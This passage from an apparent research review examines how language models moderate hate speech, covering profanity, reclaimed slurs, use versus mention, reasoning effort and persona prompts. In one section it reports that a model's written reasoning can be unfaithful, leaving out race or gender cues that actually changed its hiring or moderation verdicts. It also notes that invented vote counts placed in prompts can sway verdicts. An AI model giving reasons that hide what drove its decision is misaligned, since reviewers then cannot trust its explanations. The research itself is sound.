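The reasoning prompt told the models to check "whether the text contains profanity or offensive language" before deciding whether the text was hateful. The result of that check may unduly influence a smaller model's decision. Ye and colleagues didn't test a prompt without this check, so their results apply to this way of reasoning and to models of this size, and don't establish that reasoning itself makes models react to swear words.

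### Why Llama Guard 3 can be steady and still flag reclaimed slurs

On HateCheck, Llama Guard 3 was less affected than the other models when Ye and colleagues hid or added profanity, and it was the most accurate on harmless swearing. They attribute this to its training as a guard model. But in Chance and Chang's audit, it flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and the f-word at high rates.

Both results can hold because the tests used different words. The words Ye and colleagues added were general and named no group. Their class of harmless profane sentences also seems to exclude HateCheck's reclaimed slurs, although the published table of selection rules appears to have some rows in the wrong order. Llama Guard's policy defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people based on sensitive personal characteristics. Training on this definition could teach a model to discount "fucking",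 which refers to no group, but to treat slurs as strong evidence of hate.

A model can also give steady verdicts without understanding context. Suppose it flags any post that contains a slur or hostile wording. If a test removes the slur from a hostile sentence, the model still flags the sentence because of the other words, so it looks steady. But it also flags friendly sentences that contain the slur. A test that only removes words from hateful sentences can't detect this fault, so it also needs to include friendly sentences with slurs.

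Llama Guard also lost its advantage on REACT, where it wrongly flagged 23% of the harmless profane texts, as many as Qwen 3 14B did without reasoning and more than the other three general models. Good results in English may therefore be a poor guide to how a guard model handles swearing in other languages.

### Using hateful words and mentioning them

Reasoning could work better if models were prompted to identify the role an offensive phrase plays in a text, rather than whether the text contains one. Gligorić and colleagues tried this in 2024 with the distinction between use and mention. Somebody who writes "Jews are born greedy" is using a hateful claim, while somebody who replies that "the charge that Jews are born greedy" comes from medieval stereotypes is only mentioning it. In online arguments, people often leave out the quotation marks that would make this difference clear.

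Most of the texts in the experiment echo hateful claims like this one, so the results apply only indirectly to quoted slurs. Perspective's toxicity score wrongly flagged 20% of the counter-speech replies, compared with 11% for GPT-3.5 and 9% for GPT-4. An older version of GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged 26%.

Gligorić and colleagues also asked the models whether each text used or mentioned hateful language. GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20% of the counter-speech, and use for mention in only 4% of the hateful statements. The older GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged 53% of the replies it had mistaken for use and 10% of the others, which suggests that this confusion caused much of its over-flagging. For GPT-4 the rates were 12.5% and 7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

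The reasoning in the solved examples of their most successful prompt was short and almost identical. It classified the hateful language as "actively used" or "mentioned", then gave the verdict. This is very different from a first step that looks for profanity. Guided-CoT, the antisemitism prompt that Patel and colleagues tested, similarly directed the model's attention to quotation and the author's stance.

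GPT-4's large improvement with this prompt is based on few texts. Going by the published percentages, the number of replies it wrongly flagged fell from 23 to 4. GPT-3.5 also improved, with 78% fewer wrongful flags and only 4% fewer hateful statements caught, which raises its d′ from about 2.0 to 2.6.

The same method did not improve GPT-3.5's ability to distinguish misinformation from replies correcting it. Wrongful flags on these replies fell by 73%, but the model also caught 27% fewer of the false claims. Since d′ stayed at about 1.9, the change came entirely from a higher threshold for flagging.

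Even for hate speech, it is unclear how much the reasoning contributed, because the team didn't test the explanation and the examples together without the reasoning. Dorn and colleagues' experiment on reclaimed slurs has a similar limitation.

Abusers could also exploit a rule that excuses mentioning harmful language. Gligorić and colleagues warn that harmful content may spread as counter-speech. They also note that people disagree about whether outsiders may even mention certain slurs, especially when there is a milder way to refer to the word. A policy would need to settle that question before reasoning could help a model apply it.

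### When two posts contain the same slur

Newer models often reason without being told to, because their developers have trained them to work through a problem before answering. In *AI Reasoning Effort Mirrors Human Decision Time on Content Moderation Tasks*, Davidson (2025) studied three of these reasoning models: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. He measured how much they reasoned when choosing between two posts.

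Davidson generated 210,000 images of artificial posts resembling those on X. The posts varied in topic, type of slur or insult, other swearing, number of likes, and whether a reply agreed or disagreed. Names and profile pictures presented the users as Black or white men or women, and some accounts were anonymous. A group of 1,854 American adults viewed pairs of these posts in 2024 and chose which post in each pair was more likely to break a policy taken from X. The three models later judged the same pairs, which numbered nearly 30,000.

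The models reasoned longer about pairs that took people longer to judge. An increase of one standard deviation in the length of a model's reasoning was associated with roughly one extra second of human decision time. When both posts contained the same slur or neither contained one, people took about 4.5 seconds longer, compared with a median of 11.2 seconds for all pairs. The models' reasoning was more than one standard deviation longer, an increase of about 60% of the median length for Gemini, 100% for o3 and 280% for Grok. Davidson counted both kinds of pair as "same slur", so the extra effort reflects the lack of an obvious difference rather than the slur itself.

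When the offensive terms differed greatly, as when one post had a racist slur and the other was innocuous, people and models both decided quickly. This fits the idea that the models use the slur as a shortcut and turn to context when the slur isn't enough to decide. But a quick decision isn't necessarily careless, because under X's policy a post with a racist slur usually is the more likely violation, and a longer analysis would reach the same answer.

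Some of the hardest pairs for o3 matched a post containing a homophobic slur with one containing the variant of the n-word that ends in "a", which Davidson included as a reclaimed slur. Long reasoning seems reasonable here, since the post with the reclaimed slur may be friendly. The study measured the models' effort but did not estimate how each feature of a post affected their choices, so it does not show whether long reasoning led o3 to treat Black and white users who posted the reclaimed slur differently.

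Gemini was the only one of the three models whose reasoning Davidson could read. When two posts were equally offensive, Gemini typically noted that both broke the policy and then used another factor to distinguish them. Sometimes it treated a personal attack as worse than a statement about a group. At other times it considered the topic, the number of likes or the user's identity. Davidson didn't count how often each factor appeared.

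Attention to the user's identity would be useful if Gemini were working out whether a slur was reclaimed, but the policy in the prompt made no exception for reclaimed use and didn't mention the user's identity. If Gemini chooses between two posts with the same homophobic slur based on the users' race, more reasoning has given identity a role that the policy doesn't justify. The number of likes is easier to defend as a factor, because the prompt asked which post moderators should review first, and a popular post may do more harm.

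Davidson suggests that platforms could send posts that prompt unusually long reasoning from the model to human reviewers. This would help with posts that are hard for the model to classify. It would help less when the model misclassifies a reclaimed slur as abuse with high confidence, because the reasoning might then be short.

Cost is another obstacle, as it was for OpenAI's safety checks. Running each model on the full set of pairs cost $350 to $700, or about 1 to 2 cents per pair, though prices may have fallen since.

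### Whether the reasons explain the verdict

A moderator can't tell whether a user's identity affected Gemini's verdict by checking whether the written reasoning mentions it. The model computes its verdict from the post as well as from its reasoning, so a slur or a profile picture can influence the verdict directly, even if the reasoning leaves it out. In the hiring tests by Karvonen and Marks, decisions changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, although the written reasons mentioned neither.

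Davidson acknowledges that reasoning does not always capture how a model reached its decision. Kath and colleagues, despite their claim about keyword matching, also cite evidence that chain-of-thought reasoning can be systematically unfaithful, meaning that a model justifies a wrong answer caused by a bias in the prompt. They add that fluent explanations can mislead moderators into accepting more errors. On this evidence, a platform that shows reviewers the model's reasoning might catch fewer mistakes than one that shows them only the post.

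Explanations can also sound alike when the decisions differ. Chance and Chang compared the reasons that different models gave for the same posts, using BERTScore to measure how similar they were in meaning. The average similarity was above 0.9 for every pair of models, even though the models often disagreed about whether a slur was reclaimed. This suggests that a reviewer would struggle to tell a good decision from a bad one by the style of its explanation. It doesn't prove that the reasons were interchangeable, because BERTScore tends to be high for any two short texts on the same subject.

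Changing the post gives better evidence of what drives a verdict than the model's written reasoning does. If hiding a swear word changes the verdict from "hateful" to "acceptable", the word mattered, even if the model wrote otherwise. To test the effect of identity, a tester can keep the post fixed, change only the profile, and compare the verdicts with and without written reasoning. If reasoning reduces reliance on keywords, harmless posts that contain a slur or swear word should pass more often with reasoning than without it, while hateful posts should be flagged just as often.

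## Whether it helps to give the model an identity of its own

A prompt can state who wrote a post, as Dorn and colleagues' identity prompt did, or it can give the model a persona, such as "You are a Black woman with liberal views." The writer's identity can change the correct verdict on the post. A persona adds no information about the post, so under a fixed policy the correct verdict stays the same. The persona is useful only if it helps the model reach that verdict, or if the platform wants to know how a certain group would react.

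### The case for personas

People from different groups judge the same posts differently. In the posts that Draetta, Lo and colleagues used for *Testing LLMs' Sensitivity to Sociodemographics in Offensive Speech Detection*, more conservative annotators were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. A model's default judgement also resembles some groups' more than others'. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested 23 open models without a persona in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, and most matched white annotators' ratings more closely than Black or Asian annotators'. A persona might supply the missing point of view at a much lower cost than recruiting more people.

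Gajewska, Derbent and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP*, expected a model to recognise hatred of a group better when it was given the persona of a member of that group. They gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 1,200 machine-written statements about six minorities. For every minority, a persona from the target group scored a higher F1 than a persona from a majority group. On statements about women, for example, the woman persona missed 60% of the hateful statements and the man persona missed 69%.

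Without any persona, however, Gemini missed only 46%. Its F1 was also highest in this condition for all six groups, although the paper describes results without a persona as typically falling between those of the two persona conditions. The personas mainly made Gemini less likely to flag anything.

Gajewska and colleagues then tried richer personas. The system searched Wikipedia for background on each post and used it to write the persona's biography. The persona from the target group then did better than the model without a persona for four of the six groups. But the facts from the search may have helped more than the identity did, since the white persona did better than the one from the target group on statements about Black people and Mexicans.

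Another risk is that the system may invent a persona who already has an opinion on the subject of the post. For a post arguing that people born outside the United States should not be allowed to live there, it invented a devout Catholic from a small town who was wary of immigration and wanted stricter border controls. Nothing supported those views except a stereotype about Catholics.

### Location, personas and vote counts

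*Hate Personified* (Masud, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested three kinds of cue on Flan-T5-XXL and GPT-3.5, two models that are now outdated. For the first two, it used English posts, each labelled by annotators in five countries.

The first cue named the country where someone had made the statement, so it gave the model context rather than a persona. Flan-T5's agreement with annotators from the named country rose for all five countries. GPT-3.5 agreed more with annotators from the United States, Britain and Australia than with those from South Africa and Singapore.

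The second cue was a persona, introduced by "Suppose you are a person who is". GPT-3.5 flagged 46% of the posts when given the persona of a man, 54% with that of a woman and 58% with that of a non-binary person. It flagged 56% with the persona of a white person and 64% with that of a Black person. Personas raised or lowered agreement with the annotators' majority depending on the identity, with Cohen's kappa ranging from 0.48 to 0.61, compared with 0.52 without a persona.

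In another version, the prompt reported how such a person had supposedly labelled the post. GPT-3.5 flagged 70% of posts when a man had supposedly called them hateful and 44% when he had called them non-hateful. For Flan-T5, the figures were 53% and 0%. Changing the person's gender moved GPT-3.5's figures by at most 9 percentage points, so the supposed label affected its answers much more than the person's gender did.

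The third cue was an invented vote count, such as a claim that 75% of annotators had labelled the post hateful. The further apart two invented percentages were, the less the resulting labels agreed. If a platform put user reports into its prompts, a coordinated group could therefore get a harmless post removed. The author of a hateful post could also try writing a favourable count into the post itself. Masud and colleagues advise against including such numbers unless somebody has checked them.

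They compared each persona's labels with the majority label across all annotators, not with the labels of people from the group the persona named. Their results show that personas change the model's labels, but don't show whether the woman persona made the model judge more like women.

### Personality types

*Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) compared personas with people, using the 16 types of the Myers–Briggs test, a popular personality questionnaire with limited scientific support. Each type has four letters, such as E for extraverted or I for introverted. First, 293 people reported their type and labelled 20 tweets. The share they called hate speech ranged from under 50% for some types to 67.5% for ESFP.

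The team then gave the 16 types as personas to four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The largest published disagreement was in Qwen 2.5 7B, where the ENFP and ESFP personas, which differ in one letter, gave opposite verdicts on 63% of about 20,000 tweets. The ESFP persona leaned towards "yes" on every tweet, without distinguishing between them, so the ENFP persona must have flagged only about 37%. In the survey, people of both types had flagged more than 60%.

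The models also got one difference backwards. People whose personality type includes F, for "feeling", tended to flag more tweets than those with T, for "thinking", but in all four models the thinking personas leaned more towards "hate speech". Yuan and colleagues suspect that the models overreact to stereotyped traits in the descriptions.

The comparison probably exaggerates how much more the models varied than people. The survey had about 18 respondents per type, and averaging their answers hides individual differences. The respondents were also mostly students and researchers. Some personas hardly differed. INTJ and ISTJ, for example, disagreed on only 8% of the tweets.

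### The same accuracy with different mistakes

Political personas bear more clearly on fairness. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2025) studies six models that judged hateful text and memes under such personas. The University of Queensland announced the study in *How AI bias can creep into online content moderation* (April 2026). The researchers had each model answer a 62-question political test as 200,000 invented people, then kept 400 of the most extreme personas per model.

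Personas changed the average accuracy of the three text models by no more than 1.3 percentage points on 10,000 texts. Two of the three models that judged memes lost about 1 point or less, while the third, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fell from 63.8% to 57.3%.

The personas' politics changed the kinds of mistakes more than the accuracy. With personas from the authoritarian right, Llama 3.1 70B caught 73.8% of the hateful texts, and 51.1% of its flags were correct. With personas from the libertarian left, it caught 83.5%, and 49.5% of its flags were correct. These figures imply that the model flagged about 210 more hateful texts and 310 more harmless ones with the left-wing personas. The extra correct flags offset most of the extra wrong ones, so accuracy differed by only 1 point.

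A second test used 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups, all of which the dataset's annotators had labelled hateful. The table shows the share that Llama 3.1 70B flagged:

| Group under attack | Left-wing personas | Right-wing personas |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 70% | 51% |
| Democrats | 65% | 49% |
| Left-wingers | 61% | 41% |
| Conservatives | 54% | 62% |
| Republicans | 56% | 68% |
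| Right-wingers | 63% | 76% |

Each persona was better at catching attacks on its own side. This difference wouldn't show in the total for a test with equal numbers of attacks on Democrats and Republicans, where the left-wing personas would catch about 60% of the attacks and the right-wing ones about 59%. Many hate speech policies don't protect political groups, but a policy that does should protect both parties equally.

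A persona is itself an identity cue, and here it added a bias that depended on which group was attacked. Qwen 2.5 32B showed the same pattern. The smallest text model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged more attacks on every group when given a left-wing persona, which is closer to lowering the threshold for flagging.

Civelli and colleagues chose extreme personas to make any effect visible, so ordinary ones would probably differ less. The test also included no acceptable political criticism, so it can't show whether the personas wrongly flag criticism of their own side. The university's researchers recommend that neutral arbiters oversee high-stakes moderation. A model without a persona isn't a neutral arbiter, because its judgements already match some groups' judgements better than others'.

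### Profiles of real annotators

A fairer test of personas gives the model the profiles of people who have judged the same posts. Draetta and colleagues presented such a test at a workshop in October 2025, using five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In their data, 176 Americans had made 3,094 judgements of 627 posts. For each judgement, the researchers gave the model the annotator's gender, race, political leaning or some combination of these, and counted its answer as correct if it matched the annotator's.

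The profiles had little effect. Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer with a full profile as with none in 97.5% of cases. Three of the models improved slightly with some combination of traits, but none of these gains was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The other two did worse with every profile. Ministral 8B, for instance, correctly passed 27% of the inoffensive cases without a profile and 20% with a full one.

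Llama did best when the prompt gave it a race and a political leaning. Compared with having no profile, it made 47 fewer wrongful flags but missed 23 more offensive cases. Its d′, which measures how well it separates offensive from inoffensive cases, stayed at about 1.6, so most of the change came from a higher threshold for flagging.

Many of the posts were in African American English. Llama wrongly flagged 27% of the inoffensive cases in this dialect as offensive, and 26% of the others. Draetta and colleagues conclude that Llama tends to call the dialect offensive when it isn't, because 64% of its flags on posts in the dialect were correct, compared with 87% on other posts. But a larger share of the posts in dialect were inoffensive, which lowers that percentage even if the model treats both kinds alike. There could still be a gap that these error rates don't show, because the annotators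 may have been biased in judging the dialect.

Vulgar language made a much larger difference. Llama wrongly flagged 42.5% of the inoffensive cases with vulgar words and 15.7% of those without. It flagged an affectionate greeting that used the b-word and a post that argued only Black people should use the n-word. It flagged the post even though the prompt gave it a profile and a solved example with nearly the same opinion, marked as not offensive.

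### Moving towards a group or towards a stereotype

The small models in the workshop paper might simply have ignored their profiles. Occhipinti and colleagues tested models of up to 70 billion parameters and measured whether each persona brought a model closer to the group it named. People had rated the same texts on a five-point scale, and the models gave a probability for each point. The team compared the two sets of ratings with this score:

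similarity = 1 − (average number of steps the ratings must move to match ÷ 4)

A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means all the ratings lie at opposite ends of the scale. Comparing the whole spread of ratings matters because two groups can have the same average even when one is united and the other is split.

Averaged over all groups, personas had almost no effect on models trained to follow instructions. But when these models rated offensiveness, the Black persona lowered their similarity to Black annotators by 0.074, moving their ratings about 0.3 steps further from those annotators' ratings. The Asian and woman personas each lowered similarity to their groups by 0.035, and the Black woman persona lowered similarity to its group by 0.087. Across all 23 models, model size had no clear relation to how much a persona helped.

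The direction of the changes suggests stereotyping. On a scale from 0 to 1, women's offensiveness ratings were only 0.003 above the overall average, but the woman persona raised these models' ratings by 0.039. Black annotators rated the texts 0.052 above average, and the Black persona raised the models' ratings by 0.080, which exaggerates a real difference.

Exaggeration explains only part of the loss of similarity. The models trained to follow instructions seem to have rated offensiveness too high already, so even a shift of the right size would have taken them further from the annotators. Personas brought the versions without that training closer to nearly every group, mostly by lowering ratings that had been too high. Neither result shows that a model had learned how a particular group judges offensiveness.

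Larger models also over-flag with or without a persona. In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (January 2026), Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues gave 21 personas to Mistral Medium, Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and had the models sort 500 posts into normal, offensive and hateful. Under every persona, each model rated the posts as more severe on average than the annotators had. Most personas made Mistral more accurate, but all of them made Qwen less accurate, so a platform couldn't assume that a persona that worked in one model would work in its next one.

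Professional roles, such as the sociolinguistics expert in Chance and Chang's steered prompt, are also personas. Civelli and colleagues cite a test of 162 roles on factual questions, in which adding a role did not improve performance.

### Using many personas to find disputed posts

Supporters of personas can stop claiming that one persona represents a group and instead use many personas to find posts on which people would disagree, which a single verdict hides. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined a dataset in which three people had labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. 42.6% of the disagreement was about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, and a majority vote discards this disagreement. Models trained on the resulting labels were at least 22 percentage points less accurate on the disputed posts than on the others.

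Draetta and colleagues cite earlier work in which prompts with demographic profiles helped to identify ambiguous posts, though they did not reliably improve the labels. The strong disagreement between political personas could also help platforms identify politically contested posts.

A platform would have to use varied personas and keep their individual verdicts visible, because averaging them would hide the disagreement again. One persona per group wouldn't be enough, since members of the same community often disagree about slurs. But with many personas, at least one often dissents. In the Queensland study, which used 400, this happened on 41% to 48% of the general texts and 84% to 96% of the political posts, depending on the model. Sending all of these to human reviewers would defeat the purpose of automation, so the platform would need to set a minimum share of dissenting personas for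 a text to be reviewed.

The prompts themselves would also cause some of the disagreement. Qwen's ESFP persona disagreed with the others on every tweet they passed, so its disagreement doesn't help identify ambiguous tweets. More elaborate methods don't fully solve this kind of problem. *Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling* (2026) reports that personas still differed in performance under every method it tested.

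A platform could check the idea by having people from the relevant groups label posts on which the model's verdict varies with its persona, along with posts on which the model is unsure of its verdict without any persona. Finding the second set takes only one run per post. If personas are worth the extra runs, people should disagree more often about the first set.
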